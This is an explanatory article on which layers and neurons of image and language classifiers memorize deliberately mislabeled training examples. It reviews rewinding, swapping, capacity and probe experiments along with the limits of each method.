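# Which layers and neurons memorize mislabeled training examples

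## What it means to memorize a wrong label, and to say where

A neural network that sorts images or sentences into classes learns from labeled examples, and in real datasets some of the labels are wrong. If training goes on long enough, a large network learns to reproduce the wrong labels for exactly those examples, which researchers call memorization. Suppose one photograph of a cat is labeled "dog". Nothing in the image indicates that label, so a network that answers "dog" for it and "cat" for other cats must have kept some trace of that training example in its weights.

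If a network stored a memorized wrong label in one layer or a few neurons, an engineer could remove it after training and keep everything else the network had learned. Papers disagree on whether memorization is this localized. Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, place it mainly in the last layers, while Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, find it spread across many layers. The disagreement comes partly from conflicting evidence and partly from the word "where", which covers several questions that call for different experiments.

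### Layers, weights and changed labels

The classifiers discussed here are stacks of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer below and computes a new list, called its activations, which varies with the input. The last layer produces one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. A layer's weights are the numbers that determine how it computes its activations, and after training they are the same for every input. Layer l computes z_l = F_l(z_{l−1}; θ_l), where z_l is its activations and θ_l is its weights. A neuron is one entry in a layer's list or, in a convolutional image network, one channel, which is the output of a single filter over the whole image.

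Training adjusts all the weights in small steps so that the given labels score higher. One pass through the training set is an epoch, and a copy of the weights saved during training is a checkpoint. Anything the network retains about a wrong label must be in the weights, since only they remain after training. In many experiments, though, researchers measure activations, which are easier to interpret, and use them to infer something about the weights.

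To study wrong labels in a controlled way, experimenters take a dataset with good labels and make some of them wrong. Maini and colleagues changed 10% of the labels in their image datasets to random incorrect classes. Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, did the same to 15% of the examples in twelve language datasets. Stephenson and colleagues reassigned labels at random without excluding the correct one, so a few of their "permuted" examples kept the right label by chance. Examples with changed labels are called mislabeled, and the rest are called clean.

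The experimenter has kept the original labels and can therefore compare the network's output on each mislabeled example with both labels. Wrong-label accuracy is the share of these examples for which the network outputs the label used in training, and true-label accuracy is the share for which it outputs the original label. If a picture of a cat was labeled "dog" in training, the output "dog" counts toward wrong-label accuracy and "cat" toward true-label accuracy. With more than two classes, the two accuracies need not add up to 100%, because the network can also output another label, such as "frog".

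### The course of training

Networks fit correct labels faster than wrong ones. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) trained a small perceptron with two hidden layers of 512 neurons on the 60,000 handwritten digits of the MNIST training set, after changing 20, 40, 60 or 80% of the labels to a random wrong digit. They trained it for 200 epochs, ten times at each noise rate, and tracked how often it gave mislabeled digits their true label and how often it gave them their assigned wrong label. After five epochs, it still gave 96% of mislabeled digits their true label at the lowest noise rate and 83% at the highest, and gave at most 3% their assigned wrong label. The network started fitting the wrong labels around epochs 10 to 12, was halfway through around epochs 18 to 23, and ended up fitting 96 to 98% of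 them. Accuracy on new digits peaked before the network started fitting wrong labels, between epochs 3 and 6, and then declined. With 40% of the labels wrong, it fell from a peak of 96.5% to 65.9% at the end of training.

Stephenson and colleagues saw the same order of events in VGG-16, a much deeper image network, trained on the hundred classes of photographs in CIFAR-100. The network first gave many mislabeled images their true label, although it was never trained on that label for them. The researchers attribute this to features learned from clean examples carrying over to mislabeled ones. So to memorize a wrong label, the network usually has to replace a correct answer it already gives. The change from the true label to the assigned one is not always direct. Baygorrea and Gomes found that, with 80% noise, their network gave 36% of the mislabeled digits neither label around epoch 16. By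 the end of training, that share had fallen to 3%.

### What wrong-label accuracy looks like without memorization

A network that has memorized nothing will still sometimes output the assigned wrong label by ordinary error. Suppose a ten-class network is right on 90% of images and spreads its errors evenly over the nine wrong classes. Only one of those classes is the label that a given mislabeled example carried in training, so the network outputs that label 10% ÷ 9, or about 1.1%, of the time. In general, the baseline for a network with accuracy a on N classes is (1 − a)/(N − 1). A baseline of 10% would be right for a network that guesses blindly among ten classes, but not for one with 90% accuracy. So if a treatment lowers wrong-label accuracy from 99% to 10% without otherwise impairing the network, a good part of the memorization remains.

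Baygorrea and Gomes measured this chance level by counting how often the network mistook each true digit for each wrong one, whether or not that image's label had been changed. After one epoch, the baseline was between 0.5% and 2.1% for random wrong labels at noise rates up to 80%. It was far higher under what they call pair-flip noise, where every changed label moves to the next digit up, so that a changed 3 always becomes a 4. With 40% of the labels flipped this way, the baseline was 19%, because the network learned "some 3s are 4s" as a general pattern and applied it to correctly labeled 3s too. Wrong-label accuracy was 21% at that point. Subtracting the baseline and rescaling, (0.21 − 0.19)/(1 − 0.19), leaves about 2%, so the network had memorized almost no individual examples.

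In a two-class task, the assigned wrong label is the only possible wrong answer, so the same 90%-accurate network outputs it 10% of the time. Figures from two-class language tasks and ten-class image tasks therefore need different baselines.

### Three questions in one word

"Where" can mean the layer at which the wrong label becomes readable. Experimenters look for this layer with a probe, a simple classifier that tries to read a label from the activations of a single layer. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, put a probe after each of a series of layers. For a given image, each probe finds the 30 training images with the most similar activations and takes a vote among their labels. The image's prediction depth is the earliest layer from which all the probes agree with the network's final answer. Prediction depth doesn't show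 which layers store the label. The activations of layer 8, for example, depend on the weights in layers 1 to 8, so a label that first becomes readable there may rest on small shifts in every earlier layer. The later layers also may not use a label that a probe can read.

"Where" can also mean the weights that the network needs to output the wrong label. To find them, the experimenter disables or replaces part of the network and checks whether it still outputs that label. The experimenter can set a neuron's output to zero (ablation), restore a layer's weights from an earlier epoch (layer rewinding), or replace a whole layer with its counterpart from a network trained on correct labels (layer swapping).

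A third meaning is the weights that are enough to produce the wrong label. Testing this requires adding something to a network rather than removing it, for instance by copying layers from the network that memorized into one that did not and checking whether the second network then produces the wrong labels.

Layer retraining gives evidence about both need and sufficiency. The experimenter resets one layer, freezes the others, and retrains the reset layer on clean examples only. If the network still outputs the wrong labels, the frozen layers held enough information to produce them, and the old contents of the reset layer were not needed. Maini and colleagues point out that the opposite result is inconclusive. If the wrong labels disappear, the old layer may have held them, or retraining may have produced a different solution that fits the clean examples equally well but does not pass the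 wrong labels on.

### Resetting one layer at a time

Zhang, Bengio and Singer introduced layer rewinding in *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019) to test whether every layer of an oversized network contributes to its performance. They were not studying wrong labels. They saved the random weights from before training and the weights at every epoch. After training, they reset a single layer to one of these checkpoints, left the other layers as they were, and measured the error on test images with no further training. In a variant, they filled the layer with new random numbers instead.

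In a network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons, trained on MNIST, replacing any layer's weights with new random values reduced the network to guessing. Resetting a layer to its original starting weights did serious harm in the first layer but little in the others, even though those weights were also random. This is probably because the rest of the network had trained alongside those particular values and had come to rely on them. How far a layer's weights moved during training showed no obvious relation to how much the reset hurt performance, so measuring weight changes can't replace the reset experiment.

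Zhang and colleagues called a layer "ambient" if resetting it barely affects the network's performance and "critical" if resetting it ruins that performance. The journal version, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2022), uses "robust" instead of "ambient". In VGG networks, the critical layers were the early ones. In residual networks, where shortcut connections carry activations past each block of layers, they were scattered along the whole depth. Most blocks of a large residual network could be reset individually with little effect. In a 152-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, resetting a typical block raised the test error from 8.5% to 8.7% on average. These results are about ordinary classification. Stephenson and colleagues and Maini and colleagues later applied the method to mislabeled examples, where its results can be misleading in two ways.

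### When undoing a layer changes nothing

Suppose a network gives a mislabeled image a score of 4 for its true class, because it recognizes what is in the picture. Three layers have each learned to add 3 to the score of the wrong class, which brings it to 9, so the network outputs the wrong label. Rewinding any one of the three layers to a checkpoint from before memorization lowers the wrong class's score to 6, which is still higher than 4, so the prediction doesn't change. Rewinding two of them together lowers it to 3, and the network then predicts the true label.

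All the memorization is in these three layers, and it is stored redundantly. Any two of them are enough to produce the wrong label, but one alone is not. Someone who tests one layer at a time would find that no single layer is needed, and might wrongly conclude that none of the three has anything to do with the wrong label. If each layer added 5 instead, one layer alone would be enough, and the experimenter would have to undo all three to bring the true label back.

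Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, works out an exact version of such a model, in which separate components each add to a score and the sign of the total decides between two answers. Removing a set of components subtracts the sum of their contributions, and the decision flips only if that sum exceeds the margin. In the example above, the margin is 5, so removing one layer, which subtracts 3, leaves the decision unchanged, while removing two subtracts 6 and flips it.

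Khemais also proves that each component in a group can be sufficient to flip a decision while none is necessary to keep it. Suppose an input has a total score of −1, to which several components each contribute −0.5, and on a second input each would contribute +1. Copying one component's contribution from the second input raises the first input's score by 1.5, to +0.5, which flips the decision. Deleting that component raises the score by only 0.5, to −0.5, so the decision stands. Such components will look decisive in experiments that only insert contributions and unimportant in experiments that only remove them.

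Philosophers call this problem overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses their standard example, in which two children throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock would have broken the bottle, so its breaking depends on neither rock alone. Mueller recommends testing sets of components as well as single ones, using both removal and injection. Mueller also notes that in neural networks several causes of one effect usually add up, so each one's contribution can be measured. In the worked example, rewinding one layer shrinks the wrong class's lead from 5 to 2. The predicted class stays the same, so an experimenter can see the change only by recording the scores. Contributions are harder to detect when the score levels off, so that a second or third hardly raises it. Removing one then leaves even the score almost unchanged.

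Zhang and colleagues found the same thing in trained networks. In a network with five hidden layers, the layers above the first were each robust when reset alone, but resetting them all together did great damage. Resetting alternate layers did much less. The damage thus depends on which layers are reset together as well as how many. For memorized labels, Dankers and Titov report that on two language tasks they had to change 7 to 10 of a network's 12 layers to undo memorization fully. They tried only blocks of neighbouring layers, which is reasonable because twelve layers form 78 such blocks but 4,095 possible sets.

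Layers in a real network also interact. What a layer contributes depends on the activations it receives, so rewinding a lower layer changes what the upper ones add, and sometimes they make up for the loss. Khemais tested the additive model, which ignores these interactions, on small transformers trained on an artificial task. Over 39 ablations, the model tended to predict the damaged network's behavior less accurately when the components interacted more (a rank correlation of −0.83). The arithmetic with 4 and 3 explains how a null result can mislead, but it does not give the number of layers that a real network would need to lose.

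### When undoing a layer breaks everything

The opposite error is to attribute too much memorization to a layer. If a first layer only detects edges, it stores nothing about any particular training image. But every later layer depends on it, so resetting it to random weights leaves the network unable to classify anything. Wrong-label accuracy then collapses, and someone who looked only at that number would conclude that the first layer stored the wrong labels.

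Clean examples expose the mistake, because accuracy on them collapses too. Maini and colleagues found that this is a live concern: the layers whose rewinding hurt mislabeled examples were largely the same ones that mattered for clean examples. For a ten-class network that would be 90% accurate without memorization, the outcomes look roughly like this:

| State of the network after the change | Accuracy on clean examples | Wrong-label accuracy | True-label accuracy |
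|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization intact | near 100% | near 100% | near 0% |
| Wrong labels gone, the rest intact | 90% or more | about 1% | about 90% |
| Network broken | about 10% | about 10% | about 10% |

A broken network scores higher on wrong labels than a healthy one that has forgotten them, which is another reason not to interpret wrong-label accuracy alone. In their swapping experiments, Dankers and Titov control for this by counting a drop in performance on mislabeled examples as evidence about a layer only if performance on clean examples does not also drop. The average error on clean examples across their swapped networks was 0.3%.

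Even with this control, a layer can appear to store a wrong label when it doesn't. In the worked example, the mislabeled image's label leads by only 5 points because the image's content supports a different class. A clean image's content supports its label, so its lead may well be larger. If it is larger than 6 points, damage that takes 6 points off the leading class would change the prediction for the mislabeled image but not for the clean one, even though the damaged layer held nothing about either. Dankers and Titov judge layer swapping and retraining more reliable for showing which layers are not crucial to memorization than for showing which ones are.

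## Class geometry and layer rewinding in VGG-16

The view that late layers memorize grew out of comparisons between networks trained on real and random labels. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, trained five networks on the real labels of CIFAR-10 and five on one fixed random shuffle of them. They measured how well a linear transformation could match each layer's activations in one network to those in another. The early layers were about equally similar across all the networks, but in the later layers the networks trained on real labels resembled one another much more than those trained on random labels did. Cohen, Giryes and Sapiro (2018), in *DNN or k-NN*, fitted probes at successive depths in a wide residual network. With real labels the probes became gradually more accurate with depth, while with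 random labels they could recover the training labels only in the last layers. Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, estimated each layer's intrinsic dimension, which is how many numbers it takes to describe where an image's activations lie within the layer. In a small network trained on MNIST, it fell toward the output when the labels were real, but grew considerably in the second half of the network when they were shuffled.

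In each of these comparisons the labels were either all real or all random. A network trained only on random labels has no correct pattern to learn, so it can't show what happens when one network both learns the classes and memorizes exceptions to them. Stephenson and colleagues studied that mixed case by measuring activations layer by layer, then trying to undo the memorization by changing the layers where it had appeared.

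### Networks, labels and groups of images

Stephenson and colleagues trained three convolutional networks on CIFAR-100: AlexNet with five convolutional layers, VGG-16 with thirteen, and the residual network ResNet-18. VGG-16 ends in three linear layers, in which every neuron receives input from every neuron in the layer below, while the other two networks end in one. They randomly reassigned a fixed share of the labels, 50% in the main accuracy curves, and stopped training when a network fit more than 99% of its training labels or had run for 1,000 epochs. They used the same optimizer settings throughout, which reduced accuracy somewhat but worked at every noise level. They say they trained without regularization, meaning techniques that discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely, but their list of VGG-16's layers includes dropout, which switches off random neurons during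 training, in the first two linear layers.

The analysis used clean training images, test images, and mislabeled images. The mislabeled images were grouped both by the labels assigned in training ("permuted" in the paper) and by their true labels ("restored"). This regrouping happened only in the analysis.

About one in a hundred reassigned labels matched the true label, and the researchers deliberately kept these. If reassigned labels were always wrong, a picture reassigned to "wolf" would never show a wolf, and the network could use this weak pattern instead of memorizing.

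### Manifold capacity

To see how well a layer separates the classes, Stephenson and colleagues recorded its activations for 50 images from each of the 100 classes. If the layer has N neurons, each image is a point in N-dimensional space, and the 50 images of a class form a cloud of points called an object manifold. Suppose each class is assigned at random to one of two sides, with wolves and buses on one, for example, and tulips and bears on the other. A flat boundary between the two sides is easier to find in a space with more dimensions. Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, describe a sharp switch. For P classes, such a boundary almost always exists when N is above a certain size and almost never exists when N is below it. Manifold capacity is the ratio P/N at the switch. If the switch for 100 classes occurs at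 1,000 dimensions, the capacity is 0.1, and if tighter clouds lower it to 250 dimensions, the capacity is 0.4.

If the points in each cloud have nothing in common, separating P clouds of M points is as hard as separating P × M unrelated points. A flat boundary in N dimensions can typically split only about 2N unrelated points, so the capacity, P/N, is about 2/M, or 0.04 with 50 images per class. At this lower limit, 100 classes need about 2,500 dimensions. At the other extreme, where every cloud has shrunk to a single point, the capacity is 2 and 50 dimensions are enough.

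In practice, researchers estimate capacity with a formula from statistical physics that assumes large numbers of classes and neurons. Stephenson and colleagues checked the formula by varying the number of features until about half of the random splits succeeded, and the capacity they measured this way agreed with the estimate. But Ligeralde, Kuang and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised learning on spontaneous retinal activity leads to efficient neural representation geometry*, found that the formula overestimated capacity in one of their networks.

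A class is easier to separate when its cloud is small and extends in few directions. For a given split, each class has at most one anchor point, a point in its cloud that helps determine where the boundary lies. The anchor point shifts when the other classes move or change sides. The manifold radius is how far the anchor points spread relative to the distance between classes, and the manifold dimension is roughly the number of directions in which they spread. In an AlexNet trained on correctly labeled photographs, Cohen, Chung and colleagues found that the dimension fell from more than 80 near the input to about 20 just before the output, while the radius fell from above 1.4 to 0.8 and capacity rose. When they shuffled the images among the classes for the analysis, capacity and geometry were the same at every depth.

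Mislabeled images grouped by their assigned labels start out much like those shuffled classes. Fifty images with the random label "wolf" might show a bus, a tulip and 48 other things, so their capacity should be near 0.04. If a layer's capacity for these groups is well above 0.04, its activations are more similar for images with the same assigned label, and a linear classifier could use that similarity. Capacity therefore shows at which layer a label becomes readable from the activations, as Baldock and colleagues' prediction depth does.

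### Geometry before and after memorization

Stephenson and colleagues compared two moments in training: the best epoch, when test accuracy peaked, and the last epoch, when the network had memorized the wrong labels. In VGG-16, capacity changed with depth as follows:

| Images | Best epoch | Last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Rises with depth | Rises with depth |
| Test | Rises with depth | Rises, then falls behind clean images in the last layers |
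| Mislabeled, grouped by true label | Rises with depth, like test images | Rises, then drops below its best-epoch level in the last layers |
| Mislabeled, grouped by assigned label | Near the floor in every layer | Near the floor, then rises sharply in the last layers |

The sharp rise begins at layer 16, the twelfth of the thirteen convolutional layers in the paper's list. Radius and dimension also fall there for images that share an assigned label. The earlier layers had begun to separate those images by true class, but the true classes become mixed again in the same layers where radius and dimension fall. The earlier layers changed little between the two epochs. At the end of training, a two-dimensional map of the activations at layer 15 still shows the mislabeled images partly sorted by true class.

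In ResNet-18, too, capacity for the assigned labels stayed near the floor until the final two layers, on both CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Tiny ImageNet is a larger and harder set of photographs, which the network had only partly memorized after 1,000 epochs. In AlexNet, capacity rose over the final three layers, but more weakly. The researchers also varied the share of reassigned labels from none to all, and capacity for the assigned labels stayed near the floor in the first and middle convolutional layers at every share.

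Stephenson and colleagues also trained a fully connected network with five hidden layers on artificial classes, each a sphere of random points. In this network, the assigned labels, including the wrong ones, began to separate earlier, after the second layer. Memorization may therefore occur only in the last two or three layers when the network is convolutional, when the data are photographs, or when both are true.

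A capacity near the floor in the early layers rules out a large regrouping of images by wrong label, but it does not rule out a contribution from those layers to memorization. Suppose that memorization moved each mislabeled image in layer 5 slightly toward others with the same assigned label, by much less than the ordinary differences between images. The clouds would stay almost as wide and the capacity would hardly change, but later layers could still amplify the shift until it decided the prediction. Early layers also have to pass on enough detail to tell a mislabeled bus from the correctly labeled buses, since no later layer can separate images that arrive with identical activations.

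### Rewinding the last convolutional layer

If memorization happens mostly in the later layers, changing only their weights should undo it. To test this, Stephenson and colleagues trained VGG-16 for 1,000 epochs, reset one layer at a time to its weights from an earlier checkpoint, and measured training and test accuracy.

Rewinding only the final convolutional layer restored most of the lost test accuracy. The rewound network was more than 90% as accurate as the best early-stopped model, which is the network at the point in training when test accuracy peaked. For example, if the early-stopped model had 40% accuracy, the rewound network would have more than 36%.

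The three linear layers that follow kept their final weights throughout. Based on the layer sizes in the paper, they hold about 19 million of the network's 34 million weights, compared with 2.4 million in the final convolutional layer. The recovery therefore occurred even though more than half of the weights, all at the very end of the network, stayed as they were after memorization. This fits poorly with a literal reading of "the last layers memorize". At least for test images, the linear layers still assigned mostly correct classes once the layer below them produced activations close to its earlier ones.

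As the researchers rewound a late layer to later and later checkpoints, test accuracy first rose, then fell once the layer reached its memorizing state. For early layers, accuracy rose steadily toward that of the final network, so no earlier checkpoint improved on the final one.

Repeated runs on the other networks gave similar results. In AlexNet, rewinding the last layer recovered a significant part of the lost test accuracy, averaged over ten runs. In ResNet-18, the final two layers showed the effect over four runs. Rewinding the last layer gave the best test accuracy when it went all the way back to epoch 0, the random weights before training. The rest of the network could evidently classify new images without what that layer had learned, which agrees with what Zhang and colleagues found for many layers of networks trained on correct labels.

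The training-set accuracy curves show that the weights of VGG-16's early layers take longer to settle than those of its late layers, although the geometry of the early activations settles first. Rewinding an early layer to even a fairly late checkpoint lowers training accuracy, so the early layers kept changing in ways that the finished network relies on. Those changes might help the network produce wrong labels, or they might only keep the early layers compatible with later ones.

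### Why wrong labels have little effect at first

Stephenson and colleagues also offer an explanation of why memorization starts late in training. Their argument concerns the gradient, which gives the change in each weight that would lower the training error fastest. Consider the weight that connects neuron β in the next-to-last layer to the score for class α. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient for this weight is the sum of two parts:

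- label-dependent part: −⟨P_L(α|x) · (φ_β(x) − φ̄_β)⟩
- label-independent part: +⟨P_M(α|x) · (φ_β(x) − φ̄_β)⟩

The angle brackets stand for an average over all training images. φ_β(x) is the neuron's activation for image x, and φ̄_β is its average activation. P_L(α|x) is 1 if the image is labeled α and 0 otherwise, while P_M(α|x) is the probability the network assigns to class α.

Before training, the network gives every class nearly the same probability, so P_M is almost constant. The deviations from the neuron's average then cancel, and the label-independent part nearly vanishes. The label-dependent part sums the deviations for images labeled α. Pictures of wolves share features, so they tend to push the same neurons above or below average, and their deviations accumulate. Images randomly labeled "wolf" push a given neuron above average about as often as below, so their deviations mostly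 cancel.

A rough calculation shows the size of the effect. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so with half the labels reassigned, about 250 clean and 250 mislabeled images carry the label "wolf". Suppose a neuron's activation typically varies by 1 around its average and is 0.5 higher for real wolves. The clean images then contribute 250 × 0.5 = 125 to the sum, while the mislabeled images contribute a random remainder of about √250, or 16. The clean images therefore have about eight times as much influence on this weight. This ratio grows with the number of images per class, because the clean sum increases in proportion to that number and the random remainder increases only with its square root.

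Each mislabeled image still produces a gradient about as large as a clean image's, but the sum of these gradients is small. Once the network fits the clean images, P_M matches P_L for them and the two parts of their gradient cancel. The images the network has not yet fitted then account for more of the total gradient. In VGG-16, Stephenson and colleagues measured a much larger label-dependent gradient from clean images than from mislabeled ones early in training. In the last phase, both groups contributed similarly to the total gradient.

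This order is not universal. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) describes networks that fit wrong labels faster than clean ones in the first epochs when every training step uses the whole dataset. This happened on modular arithmetic, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock, and with a three-layer network on MNIST. The gradient argument requires correct labels to have some simple correlation with the inputs. Modular arithmetic has little such correlation, so the arithmetic result may be compatible with the argument. The MNIST result is harder to reconcile because handwritten digits do share simple features within a class, especially since Stephenson and colleagues derived their argument for training on the whole dataset at once.

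Even where this argument holds, it explains when memorization begins but not which layers are responsible. The same cancellation occurs in every layer, with an extra factor for how strongly the output responds to changes in that layer. Stephenson and colleagues rule out vanishing gradients as the reason layers differ. Gradients that faded on their way back from the output would leave early layers almost untrained, but those in VGG-16's early layers did not become small until well after memorization. In AlexNet, mislabeled images already produced a large label-dependent gradient in the final two layers early in training, which hints at a difference between layers. The researchers list the abrupt change with depth and the contrasting behavior of layers with similar gradients as unexplained.

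### From test accuracy to stored labels

Rewinding layers is a suitable way to test which weights the network needs, but the experiment's outcome measures do not isolate memorized labels. Test images were never in the training set, so the network has no memorized label for them. When test accuracy recovers, the network has stopped making many of the errors on new images that came with memorization, but it might still output the assigned wrong labels for many of the mislabeled training images.

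Overall training accuracy can't show which labels the network lost after rewinding, because it pools clean and mislabeled images. Suppose half of the labels are wrong and rewinding lowers training accuracy from 100% to 50%. The network may have kept every clean label and lost every wrong one, or it may have kept 80% of the clean labels and 20% of the wrong ones. Measuring accuracy on the mislabeled images against both their wrong labels and their true labels would distinguish the two cases.

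After rewinding, the network may have stopped giving mislabeled images their wrong labels, but the evidence for this is indirect. At the best epoch, mislabeled images grouped by true label had nearly the same geometry as test images, so a network rewound to near its best test accuracy might again treat the two alike. However, only one layer was rewound. The other layers had already trained for hundreds of epochs to give the mislabeled images their wrong labels, and had no such training on the test images. Maini and colleagues measured mislabeled examples separately in other networks and found that rewinding the final layers had little effect on them.

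Zhang and colleagues found that the early layers of VGG networks are the critical ones even when every label is correct, which also complicates the comparison between early and late layers. Rewinding an early layer could lower test accuracy whether or not it held traces of the wrong labels, so the lack of improvement is weak evidence that early layers store no such traces. The improvement from rewinding the final convolutional layer is better evidence that this layer does store them, since tolerance to resets would explain unchanged accuracy but not a large gain.

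Even if rewinding the final convolutional layer did remove the wrong labels, they need not have been stored there. For example, an early layer might have learned to respond to a smudge that distinguishes one mislabeled picture of a bus, and the final convolutional layer might turn this response into evidence for "wolf". Rewinding the final convolutional layer would break that link and the network would answer "bus", but the early layer would still respond to the smudge. Layer retraining could reveal this if the network answered "wolf" for that picture again after the final convolutional layer was retrained.

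## Prediction depth: the layer at which an example's label is settled

Prediction depth is measured for each image, unlike manifold capacity, which describes whole classes and so can't distinguish one mislabeled image from another. Baldock and colleagues introduced it to measure how much of a network an image must pass through before its class is clear. Most of their experiments use ordinary, mostly correct labels, but one follows wrong labels through the layers of VGG-16. They describe their results as consistent with Stephenson and colleagues' view that early layers generalize and later layers memorize.

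### Computing the depth of one image

The probes have no weights to train. The researchers place one at the input (layer 0), one after each layer, and one after the softmax, which turns the final scores into probabilities. At layer l, the probe finds the 30 training images whose activations are most similar to those of image x and returns their most common training label, c_l(x). If the network's final answer is ŷ(x), the prediction depth of x is the smallest l for which c_m(x) = ŷ(x) at every layer m ≥ l.

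Here are two invented images in a network with five layers after the input:

| Image | Votes at layers 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Network's answer | Prediction depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cat | cat, cat, cat, cat, cat, cat | cat | 0 |
| Cat labeled "dog" | cat, cat, cat, cat, dog, dog | dog | 4 |

A vote for "dog" at layer 1 would leave the second image's depth at 4, because the votes for "cat" at layers 2 and 3 would still break the agreement.

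The votes have to match the network's own prediction, which may be neither the true label nor the assigned one. A mislabeled image of a cat that the network still classifies as "cat" can have a depth of 0, so depth shows where a wrong label emerges only if the network has memorized that label. In VGG-16, Baldock and colleagues placed probes at the input, after each of the thirteen convolutions and after the softmax, so the maximum depth is 14. They left out the three linear layers at the end of Stephenson and colleagues' version, so the layer numbers in the two papers don't correspond exactly.

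### Wrong labels by epoch and by layer

For the experiment with wrong labels, the researchers randomized 40% of the CIFAR-10 training labels and trained VGG-16 five times. They plotted the network's accuracy at each epoch and the probes' accuracy at each layer of the trained network. Both plots show accuracy on clean images, test images and mislabeled images. For the mislabeled images, they show how often the prediction matched the wrong label and how often it matched the true one.

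During training, a network first predicts the true labels of mislabeled examples and in later epochs predicts the wrong labels they were assigned, as in the experiments of Baygorrea and Gomes and of Stephenson and colleagues. The probes' votes change in the same order from input to output, favoring the true label in earlier layers and the assigned label in later ones.

Individual images show a similar link between depth and training time. In VGG-16 networks trained without added label noise, Baldock and colleagues found that the lower an image's prediction depth, the earlier in training its predicted class tended to stop changing, with a correlation of 0.70 on CIFAR-10 and 0.83 on CIFAR-100.

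The plot by layer shows how a trained network processes an image. It doesn't show which weights changed when memorization began, so the resemblance between the two plots doesn't establish that the learning late in training happened in the late layers. Stephenson and colleagues' rewinding curves suggest that the early layers of VGG-16 kept changing for a long time.

### Images that look like a different class

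An image's depth can also depend on whether the network trained on it. Baldock and colleagues trained 250 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, each on a random 90% of the training images. About 225 networks therefore trained on any given image and about 25 did not, and the researchers averaged the image's depth separately over the two groups.

They say an image "looks like a different class" if its depth is low when the image is held out and high when it is trained on. Mislabeled images fall into this group. If a cat is labeled "dog", a network that never trained on the image predicts "cat", and the probes agree from the first layers on. A network that did train on it predicts "dog", and the probes agree only near the last layer. The two average depths therefore measure agreement with different predictions, which explains much of the gap between them.

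This experiment used the dataset's own labels, so the group also contains correctly labeled images that are visually misleading, such as birds flying against a blue background, which the networks mistake for airplanes. A filter that removed every image with this pattern would also remove those birds, and the researchers warn that it could treat some kinds of images unfairly.

Another of their groups, which includes ostriches, has the opposite pattern, with high depth when held out and low depth when trained on. For the 100 most extreme held-out images of these, the vote at layer 4 was correct 98% of the time and the full network only 25%. Later layers can therefore replace a correct early prediction with a wrong one even when the network has never seen the image, so a late switch from the true class to a wrong one is not by itself a sign of a memorized label.

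### What a vote among 30 neighbours can detect

Suppose a middle layer groups images by true class so well that all 30 nearest neighbours of the cat labeled "dog" are real cats. If an experimenter redraws 40% of the labels at random from all ten classes, a real cat is labeled "cat" with probability 0.6 + 0.4/10 = 0.64 and "dog" with probability 0.04. The expected vote is about 19 for "cat" and one for "dog". If the labels are independent, the chance that "dog" at least ties with "cat" is below two in a million.

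The probe can return "dog" only after the layer has brought together images that share that assigned label. Suppose some of the 30 neighbours are close for this reason and all vote "dog", while the rest are ordinary cats. With 11 such neighbours, the expected vote is 11.8 for "dog" and 12.2 for "cat". With 12, it is 12.7 for "dog" and 11.5 for "cat". More than a third of the neighbours could therefore be close because of the wrong label, and the probe would still tend to return "cat".

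The measure is thus partly biased toward late readings, although the regrouping could still happen as early as layer 3 of 14. The VGG-16 result is therefore evidence that the large regrouping comes late but, like the manifold capacity results, it does not show whether earlier layers prepare it.

The margin also depends on how the wrong labels are spread. If 40% of all cats are labeled "dog" and the rest are labeled correctly, a vote among 30 real cats splits about 18 to 12 on average, and "dog" wins roughly one time in ten. *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and DNN* (2018) examines this dependence on how concentrated the noise is. Depths measured under random noise and under pair-flip noise are therefore not directly comparable.

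Baldock and colleagues do not specify whether a training image counts as one of its own neighbours. If it does, it would always be the nearest. With 30 neighbours this hardly matters, since it would add one vote for "dog" against about 19 for "cat". With a single neighbour, each training image would be assigned its own label at every layer and have depth 0. The researchers compared 3, 10 and 30 neighbours on CIFAR-10 and found differences no larger than those between training runs, but they used the original labels.

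A linear probe errs in the other direction. When the researchers fitted logistic regression to the training images, it separated the classes completely after the first convolution. In a standard VGG-16, that layer produces 64 channels of 32 × 32 values, or 65,536 numbers per image, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. With so many dimensions, a linear classifier can fit almost any labels, including random ones. It would then predict a wrong label at layer 1 because the probe had memorized it, even if the network had not. Testing the probe on images it was not fitted to avoids this problem for true classes, but a random wrong label can't be predicted from other images unless the network has already grouped the images by their assigned labels.

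### Wrong answers from unchanged neighbourhoods

A network can output the wrong label for an image even when its late layers still represent the image similarly to others of its true class. In *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent*, Gu, Zheng and Aste (2023) examined the last layer before the classifier in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with some labels randomized. For each mislabeled image, they found the nearest neighbours among the clean training images and checked whether most belonged to the image's original class. As networks grew wider than they needed to be to fit all their training labels, more of the mislabeled images had neighbours mostly from their original class, even though the networks gave them their wrong labels.

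The mislabeled cat's activations must still differ from those of the surrounding cats in some way the classifier can use, though not enough to change which examples are its neighbours. Earlier layers may have learned to produce that difference, or it may be an ordinary quirk of the picture, in which case the classifier's weights could hold the whole association with "dog". We can't distinguish these two cases from neighbour votes.

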